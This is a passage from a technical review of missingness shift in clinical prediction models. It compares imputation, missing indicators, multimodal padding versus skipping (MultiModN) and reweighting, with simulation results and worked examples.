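In the first simulation, the tree models improved when the missing rate doubled, because the additional missing values made patients with and without an event easier to tell apart. A model that relied on measurements should do worse with more missing values.

In another simulation, Gillies and colleagues set the difference in missing rates between the two groups to 80 percentage points. They compared models that used three different imputation methods with a model that had complete data throughout.

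| Fill | Accuracy, same missingness | Accuracy, complete data | Correct alarms, same missingness | Correct alarms, complete data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (complete data throughout) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Healthy mean | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Extreme value | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Random healthy value | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Filling missing values with the healthy mean is clinically sensible, but the model's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.59 once every value was present. The model had probably learned that a value exactly equal to the mean belongs to a healthy patient, and real healthy patients rarely have exactly that value. Filling with an extreme value hurt accuracy less, but three quarters of the resulting model's alarms on complete data were false. Filling with random healthy values gave almost the same results with and without missing values,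 and these were close to the results of the model that never had missing values. Bayesian regression, which estimates a value from the other inputs and adds random variation, also kept the tree models from learning the pattern of missing values.

An 80-point difference is extreme. The largest in the Michigan records is 42 points, for lactate, and Gillies and colleagues found that smaller differences reduce accuracy less. But a model with dozens of inputs can combine many smaller differences, so the total harm could exceed what the lactate difference alone would cause.

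The success of random healthy values does not show that they work when ill patients go untested, the case where healthy fills did badly in the worked example above. If most of the gaps in training belonged to healthy patients, as in the real records, healthy values were good guesses. The test on complete data needed no guesses.

Gillies and colleagues used these findings to build PICTURE, an early-warning system, with records from 133,089 hospital stays over four years. On the test data it reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression. This result shows that a model can do well without exploiting the pattern of missing values. Because the test data came from the same institution, it doesn't show whether PICTURE would stay accurate elsewhere.

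### What multiple imputation achieved in Groenwold's simulation

Groenwold's simulation is often a starting point for discussions of this trade-off, and its details matter for how to read it. Each artificial patient has two values between 0 and 1, a predictor P that doctors can measure and a factor U that nobody records. The risk of the outcome is

P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 3P − 5U)),

and the chance that P is missing is

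P(M = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 + 2P + 2U + 4PU)).

The table compares two models. The first fills missing values with the average and adds an indicator that marks them as missing, and the second uses multiple imputation. The average error is the predicted risk minus the true risk, in percentage points.

| Missingness in use | Indicator: c-statistic | Indicator: average error | Multiple imputation: c-statistic | Multiple imputation: average error |
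|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.699 | −0.4 | 0.622 | −0.5 |
| None | 0.663 | +10.4 | 0.663 | −4.2 |
| A random half | 0.541 | −4.0 | 0.663 | −4.3 |

The 0.663 in the last row is not good evidence for multiple imputation. P is the only input, so an untested patient's record contains no information about the missing value. No valid method could rank patients as well with half of the measurements missing as with all of them.

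Groenwold's imputation used the outcome, and Groenwold assumed that missing values were handled the same way when the model was applied. The scores suggest that imputation at that stage also used the outcome. If each untested patient gets a value from measured patients with the same outcome, the completed data should give the same c-statistic as the measured patients alone. Groenwold reports c-statistics of 0.618 with unchanged missingness and 0.662 with random missingness for measured patients alone, and 0.622 and 0.663 for multiple imputation.

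Groenwold's equations can be used to estimate how well imputation would do if the missing values were drawn without using the outcome. The c-statistic under random missingness would be about 0.58, because untested patients would get values unrelated to their risk. Averaging the predictions from many draws would raise it to about 0.60. (Groenwold used a single imputed data set, so the method was not strictly multiple imputation.) Imputation would still do better than the indicator model's 0.541, but by about 0.04 to 0.06 instead of 0.12. With unchanged missingness, imputation without the outcome would also score below 0.622, so the indicator model's advantage there is larger than the table suggests.

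Both models are also biased on complete data. The indicator model overestimates risk because it learned about measured patients from a group that tended to be ill. The imputation model underestimates risk by about four points on average. Its missing values of P were filled in using measured patients, whose values were higher on average than those of unmeasured patients with the same outcome. High values therefore appeared less dangerous in the completed training data than they are. This error is built into the model's coefficients, so it persists even when every patient has a measurement.

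### The problem of imputing with the outcome

Statisticians use the outcome when they fill in training data because ignoring it can distort the estimated risk. Suppose again that half of 1,000 patients are ill and that the test is right 80% of the time, but that a random 40% of the results are missing. If the analyst draws the missing results without looking at the diagnosis, half of the ill patients and half of the healthy patients with missing results get a positive one. The completed records contain 500 positive results, of which 340 belong to ill patients, so the apparent risk of illness after a positive result is 68% instead of the true 80%. If the analyst fills gaps for ill patients from the results of other ill patients, and gaps for healthy patients from those of other healthy patients, the estimated risk is the correct 80%.

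When a doctor uses the model, the diagnosis is unknown, so half of the untested patients get a positive result regardless of their health. Their true risk is 50%, but the model predicts 80% for those with a filled-in positive result and 20% for the others. The filled-in values are no longer related to the diagnosis, as they were during training. This is an artificial missingness shift, which the analyst created without any change at the hospital.

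The problem is worse if the imputed values have no random component. Suppose the analyst estimates missing cholesterol values with the formula a + b × age + c × Y, where Y indicates heart disease. If cholesterol is plotted against age, untested patients with heart disease lie on one line and untested patients without it lie on a parallel line. During training, a model can therefore infer the diagnosis from a patient's age and imputed cholesterol, but this fails once the model is used on new patients, because Y is unknown and can't be used to fill in their missing values.

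Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, studied this with artificial data under 864 combinations of settings. Each data set had 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had the outcome, and was split evenly between training and testing. One of the two inputs had missing values. The researchers compared multiple imputation with regression imputation, which fills each gap with a single estimate and adds no random error.

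When values were also missing at deployment, models were much better calibrated if the imputation in training had also left out the outcome. Regression imputation with the outcome performed badly under every missingness mechanism. But when every patient had complete data at deployment, multiple imputation worked better with the outcome than without it. This is because a doctor with a measured positive result, as in the example above, needs the 80% figure rather than the diluted 68%.

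Sisk and colleagues describe the missingness mechanism in their study as constant, but the study includes models trained on data with gaps and used on complete data, which is a missingness shift. The results give some evidence about indicators. When missingness depended on the outcome, an indicator improved predictions as long as the gaps remained, and the model could outperform one with complete data. On complete data, the same indicator made the model underestimate the average risk. Groenwold's indicator model overestimated risk instead, because missing values in its data were a sign of good health.

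The advice to leave out the outcome may depend partly on how Sisk and colleagues scored multiple imputation. They calculated performance separately for each filled-in copy of the test data and then averaged the scores. This penalises a model that predicts 80% on one copy and 20% on another for the same untested patient. If one averages the predictions first, that patient gets 50%, which is correct, and patients with a measured result still get the correct 80% or 20%. In general, averaging over draws approximates

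P(Y | X_obs) = Σ P(Y | X_obs, x_mis) · P(x_mis | X_obs), summed over x_mis.

The first factor must come from a model of complete records, and including the outcome in the imputation helps to estimate it. The second factor must not use the new patient's outcome. Sisk and colleagues acknowledge that averaging predictions may better reflect how a model would be used.

Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, did average the predictions, and found that using the outcome in imputation made no clear difference to performance. They predicted bloodstream infections in patients with a central line, a tube into a large vein, at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. One version of their imputation never used the outcome, another used it in training but treated it as unknown in testing, and a third, which would be impossible in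 practice, used it in both.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting the infections. Their models explained less than 4% of the variation in the outcome by one common measure, so the outcome was also of little use for filling in missing inputs. The problem should be larger where inputs and outcome are closely related, as in Groenwold's simulation and the example of the test.

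When missingness depends on the outcome, even averaging reduces accuracy. At the hospital that tests every ill patient, it gives the same predictions as ignoring the mask, which are 68% accurate instead of 90%.

### What standard imputation cannot restore

This loss of accuracy follows from the purpose of imputation. Catoire and colleagues classify methods by the quantity they estimate. Multiple imputation without indicators estimates P(Y | X_obs), the prediction that ignores the mask M, while constant or other fixed imputation followed by a flexible model estimates P(Y | X_obs, M). Adding indicators to multiple imputation changes its target to P(Y | X_obs, M). The resulting model can be as accurate as separate models for each mask, but it loses its protection against a missingness shift.

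Standard imputation also assumes that values are MAR, at least after conditioning on the outcome. If doctors skip a cholesterol test because they expect a low value, imputed values drawn from tested patients of the same age will be too high. More draws will not help, because they all come from the wrong distribution. Correcting the bias requires outside information or a model of the missingness mechanism, such as a generative model of MNAR data.

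In simulations by Catoire and colleagues, multiple imputation came close to the best mask-free prediction when missingness depended on the outcome but not on the missing value. When missingness depended on the missing value, it matched neither target. Its predictions stayed close to the best mask-free prediction for patients with missing values, and the errors arose among patients with complete records. These errors have the same cause as the four-point error in Groenwold's simulation, which is that incorrectly imputed values in training distort the weight the model gives to real measurements.

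Multiple imputation can also be hard to do for one patient at a time, because standard software is designed for a whole data set. One workaround is to add each new patient to the original training data and rerun the imputation, which takes time and requires access to other patients' records. Digitale and colleagues found this infeasible for data of their size, and note that a common package that can handle single new cases refits part of its model at every call. Regression imputation needs only a stored formula and gives an answer at once, but its filled-in values carry traces of which values were missing, so it offers less protection against a model learning that pattern.

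### Comparisons from 2025

Several 2025 studies compare ways of handling missing values in health records, but most used the same missingness mechanism for training and testing, so they provide little evidence about missingness shift.

Gao and colleagues used 30,862 periods in which a patient had a central line, 970 of which led to an infection. They repeatedly split the hospital admissions at random, using two thirds for training and the rest for testing. Filling missing values with a fixed value and adding missing indicators gave an average AUROC of up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 for median imputation and 0.768 for regression imputation. Combining indicators with more elaborate imputation raised the best average only to 0.783.

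All of these records date from 2012 and 2013, and they were split at random, so the training and test data reflect the same measurement habits. Later records from the hospital might be a harder test. One input was the use of ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, which doctors there rarely ordered after 2017. Gao and colleagues also describe how the indicators could lose their value if a new rule required nurses to tick a box for every routine check, because an empty box would no longer suggest that they had found nothing wrong.

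Digitale and colleagues trained models to predict whether doctors would successfully remove a child's breathing tube, using data from 1,220 periods on a tube in a Californian intensive-care unit. They filled the real gaps to get a complete data set, then deleted values under five mechanisms and at three rates, making 20 data sets for each combination. They left the outcome out of the imputation, as a real prediction requires. The models were trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones, but the gaps in both groups were created by the same rule.

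Carrying the last measured value forward generally worked best, and the share of missing values affected performance more than the mechanism did. The first result may somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers had built the complete data set partly from neighbouring measurements, though the method also did best on values that had never been missing. The second result means that a model can cope with MNAR data if values are missing in the same way in training and in use, but it does not mean that a change of mechanism is harmless.

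The same study illustrates why good predictions don't require accurate fills. Filling gaps with the average gave the least accurate estimates of the missing numbers, but boosted trees using this fill predicted tube removal almost as well as with the best method. The average did comparatively worse in a linear model. Digitale and colleagues suggest that the trees may exploit the patterns created by filling gaps with a constant. If so, an analyst who chooses a fill by its score on held-out data may be choosing the one that reveals which values were missing.

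In *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues (2025) found that missing indicators made almost no difference. They simulated records of falls among older adults, with 250 patients and five visits each. They kept missingness the same in training and use, and used the outcome to impute missing values. In the MNAR scenario with the most missing data, only the slowest quarter of walking speeds could go missing, with a probability of 70%, so under 18% of all walking speeds were missing. The indicators may therefore have had little to add, and the study is weak evidence that they are harmless or useless in general.

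The exception is Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*. They simulated 100,000 patients for training and 100,000 for testing, with one complete and one incomplete input. They applied five missingness mechanisms to each group and ran all 25 combinations with different missing rates and strengths of association.

For a model that will have complete data in use, the best method depended on the mechanism in training:

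- If values were missing by chance or because of the complete input, multiple imputation with the outcome worked well, and so did training on complete records only.
- If missingness depended on the outcome and the complete input, only multiple imputation with the outcome worked well.
- If it depended on the missing value and the complete input, every kind of imputation harmed calibration, while training on complete records did not.
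- If it depended on the missing value and the outcome as well, every imputation method left the model poorly calibrated.

As the third case shows, imputation can be riskier than dropping incomplete records. When missingness depends only on the inputs, the complete records preserve the correct relation between inputs and outcome, and filling in the others can distort it.

For models that will be used on incomplete records, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend using the same imputation method in training, testing and deployment. They also found that testing a model on data imputed using the outcome estimates how it would perform if nothing were missing, provided the missingness mechanism doesn't depend on the missing values. Groenwold's 0.663 can fairly be described as an estimate of this kind, but a doctor with an incomplete record would want to know how well the model performs when values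 are missing.

The paper reports similar conclusions when the mechanism changed between training and testing. Refitting the imputation model on data from the new setting reduced the errors but did not remove them. The discussion of these cases is brief and not entirely consistent. In one example, gaps in the test data depended on both the missing value and the outcome, and the paper says that using the outcome in imputation gave unbiased estimates of performance. Elsewhere, it states that no method achieves this under that mechanism.

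The study also includes real records of lung operations in Manchester and Liverpool, with death within 90 days as the outcome. The researchers drew their training sets from the same registry they used for testing, so only the simulated part varied the missingness mechanism.

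## Multimodal networks: padding or skipping an absent input

An analyst can fill in a missing potassium value with a plausible number, but a plausible chest X-ray or doctor's note is much harder to invent. Networks that combine several modalities therefore usually either process a neutral placeholder in place of the absent input (padding) or leave out the part of the network that would have processed it (skipping). Skipping reduces the problem of the model learning which inputs are absent, because it removes the placeholder that the model could recognise, but the model can still learn from the gaps.

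### Parallel fusion and padding

Most multimodal networks use parallel fusion. Swamy and colleagues took their example from HAIM, a medical framework by Soenksen and colleagues. A separate encoder for each modality, usually pretrained on other data, turns the image, text or table into a list of numbers called an embedding. The framework then joins the embeddings end to end, and a final network, the decoder, turns the joined list into a prediction.

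The joined list always has the same length, so a patient without an X-ray still needs numbers in the X-ray's place. The decoder can treat these numbers as a feature. Suppose t is the text embedding, v is the image embedding, and one unit in the decoder's first layer computes

a·t + b·v + c,

where a and b are weights and c is a constant. If the image is absent and the placeholder is p, the unit computes a·t + (b·p + c). The part in brackets is the same for every patient without an image, so it works like the coefficient of a missing indicator. A placeholder of zeros does not prevent this. The bracket is then just c, while for patients with an image the same part averages c plus b times the average image embedding. Training can make that difference as large as is useful for prediction.

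Padding is still used because it lets one model serve patients with any combination of modalities, while the alternatives are inconvenient. Soenksen and colleagues, for example, trained a separate model for each task and combination of modalities, and ran more than 14,000 experiments to cover twelve tasks.

### MoDN, the forerunner

The skipping approach developed from a network for medical questionnaires. In *Modular Clinical Decision Support Networks (MoDN)*, Trottet, Vogels and colleagues used records of 3,192 consultations with feverish children aged 2 to 59 months. The consultations took place in nine outpatient departments in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, between 2014 and 2016, during a trial of software that guides health workers through a consultation.

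The software follows a decision tree, so the first answers determine which questions come next. The records therefore contain more than 200 different sets of questions. Trottet and colleagues warn that a model trained on them can easily learn from which answers are missing instead of from the answers themselves.

MoDN represents each child by a list of numbers called the state. It starts from the same state s₀ for everyone, and each question q has its own small network, an encoder E_q, that updates the state with the answer a:

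s_t = E_q(s_{t−1}, a_t).

If the health worker does not ask a question, the encoder for that question does not run. For each diagnosis d, another small network, the decoder D_d, can compute a probability from the state at any time, p_t(d) = D_d(s_t). The training loss adds up the prediction errors for all diagnoses after every answer, so the network learns to make a reasonable prediction at any point in the consultation. A penalty discourages encoders from changing the state more than necessary.

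Trottet and colleagues used 33 inputs to predict eight diagnoses, including malaria, pneumonia and anaemia. MoDN's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.749, compared with 0.651 for logistic regression and 0.620 for an ordinary neural network, both of which used averages in place of missing answers. MoDN had an advantage on every diagnosis except malaria, probably because a single rapid test largely determines that diagnosis.

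They conclude that MoDN, by design, "cannot detect cross-feature patterns in missingness". The experiment does not establish this, because the training and test children came from the same trial, with the same decision tree, and the other models were given no indicators of which values were missing. MoDN's lead could therefore come partly from better use of the information about which questions the health worker asked. Trottet and colleagues also caution that MoDN may do worse if a clinic asks the questions in a different order.

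Another, more easily verified advantage of the modular design is that a clinic can add a new test by training an encoder for it and leaving the others unchanged. When Trottet and colleagues simulated two clinics that shared only 60% of their inputs, the modular design did about as well as training on the pooled data.

### MultiModN

MultiModN extends the idea from single answers to whole modalities. For example, a network might process demographic data, vital signs over time, a chest X-ray and a doctor's note, in that order.

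1. Every patient starts with the same state.
2. The demographic encoder takes this state and the patient's demographic data, and produces a new state of the same size. The encoder for vital signs then does the same with that state and the vital signs.
3. If the patient has no X-ray, the network passes the state directly from the vital-signs encoder to the text encoder. The X-ray encoder does not run, and this patient has no effect on its training.
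4. Decoders, one for each diagnosis, read the state after every encoder that ran. Training minimises the average error of all these predictions, not just the last.

The order is fixed, but any encoder can be left out, so four modalities allow 16 routes through the network. A doctor can also see how the prediction changes after each modality. Swamy and colleagues looked at these intermediate predictions and found that the network predicted both diagnoses in their study before it had received any data, because the starting state had learned how common the diagnoses were in the training records. This shows that a state can carry information about the group of patients who reach it, even if it contains nothing about the individual.

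A network can also fill in an absent input instead of skipping it. In data from an online course, Swamy and colleagues filled gaps in students' activity with zeros, because a student with no recorded attempts at problems had not attempted any. They consider these gaps legitimate information about whether a student will pass.

Across ten tasks in medicine, education and weather forecasting, MultiModN did about as well as parallel fusion when all inputs were present.

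### The missingness experiment

Swamy and colleagues then compared the two designs on MIMIC, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. They started with 45,050 samples, each tied to the time of a chest X-ray, and kept the 921 that had all four modalities and a clear label for both diagnoses. The modalities were X-rays, measurements over time, demographic data and notes on heart ultrasounds. The diagnoses were an enlarged heart and a widened outline of the heart and central chest. Both networks received the same embeddings and differed only in how they combined them.

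The researchers made four versions of the training data by removing one modality from 0, 10, 50 or 80% of the records in one class only. In the 80% version, for example, a modality might be absent for most healthy patients and present for all ill ones. They tested each network on complete records and on records where the same modality was missing only in the other class.

With 80% missing, parallel fusion's AUROC for an enlarged heart fell to 0.385 under the reversed pattern, so it ranked patients worse than guessing. MultiModN's AUROC fell by only about 10%. For the second diagnosis, parallel fusion again did worse than guessing, and MultiModN's AUROC again fell by about 10%.

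Three control experiments narrow down what this result means:

- On complete test records, the two networks did not differ significantly, even after training with 80% missing in one class.
- When the researchers removed a modality at random in training, parallel fusion did not collapse, whether the test records were complete or also had random gaps.
- When they trained the networks on complete records and then withheld various combinations of modalities from all test patients, the differences were again not significant.

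MultiModN's advantage was therefore clear only when the pattern reversed. Despite the result of the first control, parallel fusion may still be unsafe on complete records, because its predicted risks could be much too high, as in the earlier example of the hospital that tests everyone.

The experiment is also small, with only about 92 of the 921 records in each test set. The gaps were artificial, and a complete reversal is the most extreme change possible. Swamy and colleagues did not compare MultiModN with a padded network trained with random masking, which is the obvious simpler remedy. They tested a parallel-fusion transformer on the two diagnoses, but only without missing data, and its balanced accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), repeats the experiment with the same figures.

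### Why skipping does not hide the mask

Swamy and colleagues call MultiModN the first "inherently MNAR-resistant" approach to multimodal modeling. Skipping an absent input removes the placeholder, but the network can still learn the pattern of missing inputs in two other ways.

The first is through the patients used to train each encoder. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are ill and a scan is missing for 80% of the healthy ones. The scan encoder then trains on 500 ill and 100 healthy patients, so predictions made after it average a risk of 83%. For the 400 patients without a scan, the decoder uses the state from before the scan encoder. Predictions from that state are trained on all 1,000 patients, so they average 50%. Having a scan therefore raises a patient's predicted risk, whatever the scan shows.

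Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. If missingness depends only on the diagnosis, the presence of a scan multiplies the odds of illness by

P(scan | ill) / P(scan | healthy) = 1 / 0.2 = 5.

The second way is through the later encoders. When a scan is missing, the next encoder receives a state that skipped the scan encoder. This state will usually differ from one that passed through it, so the next encoder can learn that patients without a scan are healthy.

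The table shows by how much each design would multiply the odds of illness if it learned the training data perfectly.

| Network | Scan present | Scan absent |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 5 | 0 |
| Skipping, scan comes last | 5 | 1 |
| Skipping, later encoders detect the gap | 5 | 0 |
| A model that ignores the mask | 1 | 1 |

When the scan is the last input and the network skips it if it's absent, the state before the scan is trained on all patients. The network therefore no longer learns to associate a missing scan with health, but it still learns to associate having a scan with illness.

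We can estimate how this would affect the AUROC in a reversal experiment. We assume that the other inputs alone give an AUROC of 0.80, that the scan adds nothing to them, and that their evidence, measured in log-odds, is normally distributed within each class. Networks that had learned the training data perfectly would then have the following AUROCs when the pattern reverses.

| Share missing in one class | Padding | Skipping, scan comes last |
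|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

Both designs would score 0.80 on complete test records, which agrees with the first control experiment. Skipping helps a lot under the reversed pattern, but with 80% missing the network would still be close to guessing. If later encoders detect that an input was skipped, the results are the same as with padding.

Both real networks did better than this. Parallel fusion scored 0.385 rather than 0.16, and MultiModN lost about 10% rather than a third. One plausible reason is that they had only about 740 training records each and learned the mask incompletely. If so, a larger data set could make MultiModN more vulnerable to a reversal, and the published result would overstate how well the model is protected.

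In some cases skipping would not improve the ranking. In the earlier example with a single test, a padded model gave untested patients a risk of 0%, and a skipping model would give them 50%. But both models give 56% after a negative result and 95% after a positive one, so untested patients rank last under either model, and the AUROC under the reversed pattern is still 0.16.

A transformer can also skip absent modalities by blocking attention to them. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, compared a simple network of this kind with 19 more elaborate multimodal methods on nine data sets, one of which had 23 modalities. When all the methods were tuned similarly, none reliably beat the simple one. No method had more than about a 30% probability of beating it by more than one percentage point.

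That is a good reason to start with a simple design, but it is not evidence about missingness shift, because Rheude and colleagues simulated absent modalities at set rates and did not reverse the pattern between training and testing. A transformer that blocks attention to absent modalities can also learn the pattern of missing modalities, because the set it receives differs between patients. None of the published methods that Rheude and colleagues surveyed had been evaluated with systematic tuning or significance tests, and only 11% had used cross-validation, so small reported gains in this field deserve some suspicion.

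### Later tests with absent modalities

Several papers from 2026 test networks with absent modalities, but the shifts they study are different from the one in the MultiModN experiment.

*Efficient Multimodal Inference through Adaptive Acquisition and Sequential Fusion* (Mohapatra, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct later comparison with MultiModN. It introduces SEMARC, which updates a state one modality at a time, as MultiModN does, but chooses which modality to process next and stops when more data no longer seem worth adding. On six data sets of emotions and human movements, SEMARC had an average F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.53 for MultiModN. The Multimodal Bottleneck Transformer, an older network that fuses all modalities together, beat MultiModN on five of the six.

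These results cast some doubt on the claim that processing modalities in sequence does not reduce accuracy. The difference between SEMARC and MultiModN may come partly from training. Mohapatra and colleagues trained SEMARC on random subsets of the modalities in random orders, and found that a fixed order made its predictions depend more on the sequence. If the training records start out complete, random subsets should also prevent the first of the two leaks described above, because each encoder is then trained on the same mix of classes.

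Mohapatra and colleagues also removed 10 to 40% of the modalities at test time. SEMARC matched or beat the best competing method in 21 of 24 comparisons. The absences were unrelated to the label, so this tests how well a network performs with less information, not whether it has learned a misleading pattern.

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, trained networks on text and images together, then removed the image from every test example. In 26 of the 27 combinations of network and data set, the network did best with both inputs, but without the image it did worse than a network trained on text alone. Removing the image lowered F1 by 4.7 points on average and by 20.3 points in the worst case. The drop was generally larger in networks where the two modalities interact more closely.

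The training data in this study had no gaps, so no network could have learned from them. The cause is probably similar to that in the earlier example of confounded features, where a model used one input to correct what it inferred from another and failed when the first disappeared. Sui and colleagues reduced the performance loss by editing one layer of the trained network so that it responded to its inputs more like the same layer of a text-only network. This requires a second network trained on only the remaining modality.

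The benchmark *MissBench* (2026) randomly removes modalities from human emotion data, either at one shared rate or at a separate rate for each modality. *BALM* (2026), a training paper, uses the same two settings and notes that unequal rates make the training data differ persistently from complete data. A network may then learn too little from the modality that is most often absent. In both papers the masks are independent of the label, so a network can't gain or lose by treating an absence as evidence about the label.

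*Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities* (2026) addresses cases where some data sources lack whole modalities and the outcome is more or less common in the target than in the sources. The two problems interact because the relationship between, say, scans and notes in one source depends on what share of its patients are ill. But the paper assumes that the data within each class have the same distribution everywhere, so it covers changes in the mix of classes but not in why modalities are missing.

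None of these five papers repeats the test in which a modality is missing for one class during training and for the other class when the model is used. The evidence that skipping an absent modality protects against such a change still comes from the original 921 records.

### Networks that use the missing modalities as evidence

Other researchers want the network to learn from the fact that a modality is absent. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, studied 20,000 intensive-care patients in MIMIC. About a quarter had no discharge summary, and 26% had a chest X-ray. Patients with more complete records were more likely to return to the hospital or intensive care, presumably because doctors examine sicker patients and document their care more thoroughly.

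Their network turns the mask into a short list of numbers that determine how much weight each available modality gets, so an X-ray can count for more when there is no text. The training procedure also hides modalities at random and trains the network to reconstruct them from the others, so that the combined representation keeps the content of each modality.

The second point comes after training, in a step called the rectifier. For each mask, Liang and colleagues calculate the average difference between actual outcomes and predictions in one half of the patients, and add it to the predictions for the other half. Suppose the network predicts an average readmission risk of 20% for patients with notes but no X-ray, and 26% of them are readmitted. The rectifier then adds six percentage points to the predicted risk of every such patient.

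The table shows how the AUROC rose as they added each part.

| Network | Readmission within 30 days | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple joining of embeddings | 0.717 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| With mask-dependent weights | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.894 |
| With reconstruction | 0.811 | 0.889 | 0.929 |
| With the rectifier | 0.866 | 0.982 | 0.947 |

The full network beat all 13 competing methods, and did so again on eICU, a collection of records from 208 American hospitals. But some of these figures are hard to trust. An increase from 0.889 to 0.982 from the rectifier alone is surprisingly large, because the rectifier adds the same amount to every patient with the same mask and so can't change how those patients rank against one another. Discharge summaries are also a questionable input for predicting death in hospital, since doctors normally write them when the stay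 is over.

Even if the gains are real, they depend on why inputs are missing staying the same. If an X-ray machine breaks down, more patients will have notes but no X-ray, and the rectifier will add six points to their predicted risk for no clinical reason. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that performance can fall when missingness is random or has non-clinical causes. Their approach relies on doctors continuing to order scans for the same reasons, whereas MultiModN is meant to withstand a change, so the better choice depends on whether those reasons will change.

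### Networks meant to remove the bias

In *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) aim, like Swamy and colleagues, to prevent the network from relying on the mask. They first measured how much information the mask contains about the outcome in MIMIC. The patients in their mortality data had 47 different masks across six modalities, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory values and notes. For about 29% of the survivors, the mask left little uncertainty about the outcome.

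Zhu and colleagues assume that a hidden factor, such as a hospital's policy or a patient's background, affects both the mask and the outcome. Backdoor adjustment, a standard method in causal inference, deals with such a factor by averaging the prediction over its possible values instead of inferring one value from the data. Because the factor can't be observed, they approximate it by hiding one modality at a time in complete records, grouping the resulting representations into clusters (64 for MIMIC), and mixing a weighted average of the cluster centres into each patient's representation.

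A second module splits the network into two branches, one for features that cause the outcome and one for features that only correlate with it. The second branch is trained with a loss that favours shortcuts. The researchers then combine one patient's causal features with another patient's shortcut features and train the network to predict the first patient's outcome from the mix. This should teach it to ignore the shortcuts.

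Adding both modules to existing networks improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to about 3% for mortality and 5% for readmission. The module that handles missingness contributed little. On readmission in MIMIC, removing it lowered performance by 1.0% in one network and 0.5% in another, while removing the two-branch module lowered it by 2.9% and 2.4%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the low rate of missing modalities in their data.

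The evidence has a more basic problem. A network that stops using an informative mask should do somewhat worse on test data with the same gaps, so a better score on such data suggests that the modules improve the network in some other way, such as by reducing overfitting. The method also does not fully exclude the mask, because the weights of the hidden factor's values in the adjustment formula still depend on it, and the final classifier receives features from both branches.

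### What a modality is worth

Missing modalities can also mislead researchers who want to know whether a modality is worth collecting. Researchers usually take the patients who have every modality, train one model with the modality in question and one without it, and compare the models' scores. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) shows that this comparison can be badly wrong, because patients with complete records are often unusual.

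They point out that such a comparison can cause a missingness shift. If a study finds that X-rays improve predictions, hospitals may start to X-ray more patients, and the model will then receive X-rays from people who would not have had one before. This is similar to what Groenwold calls the curse of knowing, but here the shift starts with the research that precedes the model.

Their simplest example uses 10,000 artificial records with two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one version, the label is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same (XOR). Neither input alone predicts the label, so on the whole population a model using only the second input should have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. But whether a record is complete depends on the first input, which has the same value in 80% of the complete records. In that 80%, the second input determines the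 label, so a model using only the second input reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the complete records.

The remedy is inverse probability weighting. The analyst first estimates, from the recorded information C, the probability that a patient's record is complete. Each complete record then gets the weight

1 / P(complete | C),

so that a record with a 20% chance of being complete counts for five. Choi and colleagues apply these weights both when they train the model and when they evaluate it. In the XOR example this brought the AUROC of the second input down to 0.49. In simulations, correcting both steps gave estimates closest to the true performance, and correcting only one was less accurate.

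They then asked whether chest X-rays help to detect structural heart disease in patients who already have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Of 98,397 adults at a New York hospital, only 13% had an X-ray on file. X-rays alone seemed to provide about 5% of the information about the disease before the correction, which reduced the share to 1.8%. After the correction, the AUROC was 0.82 with the ECG alone and 0.83 with both. Choi and colleagues conclude that X-rays are not independently useful for this purpose.

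The AUROCs support this conclusion better than the percentages do. The estimated information unique to X-rays was 0.01 before and after the correction. Its share of the total fell because the estimated overlap between X-rays and ECGs rose from 0.10 to 0.48, which made the total larger.

The same weighting could in principle repair the first leak in MultiModN. If a scan is missing for 80% of healthy patients in the training data, giving each healthy patient with a scan a weight of five restores the true balance of ill and healthy patients for the scan encoder. The analyst can estimate these weights because the training data include the diagnosis. The method requires that every kind of patient has some chance of a complete record, and that the data include whatever determined which inputs are missing. If doctors order X-rays for patients who seem short of breath but don't record the symptom,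 the weights will be wrong, and Choi and colleagues offer no guarantee for that case.

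## Training a predictor to rely less on the mask

An analyst who cannot fill in missing values convincingly can still change how a model trains. The methods in this section hide additional values, reweight the training records, penalise the use of inputs that are often missing, or limit how much of the mask passes through a network. Most help when the share of missing values changes. Few of the experiments change the reason values are missing, and the results in those are worse.

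### What random masking dilutes

Random masking hides a random selection of recorded inputs during training, usually a different one in each round. If the training data are complete, every gap is artificial and unrelated to the label, so in principle a model that fits the data learns P(Y | X_obs), the prediction that ignores the mask.

The method helps less when the data already have informative gaps. In the earlier hospital example, doctors test all 500 ill patients and 100 of the 500 healthy ones. The analyst then hides a random share of the 600 results, so that the model can't tell a hidden result from a test that nobody ordered.

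| Share of results hidden | Risk without a result | Risk after a positive | Risk after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% | 56% |
| 20% | 19% | 95% | 56% |
| 50% | 36% | 95% | 56% |
| 90% | 48% | 95% | 56% |

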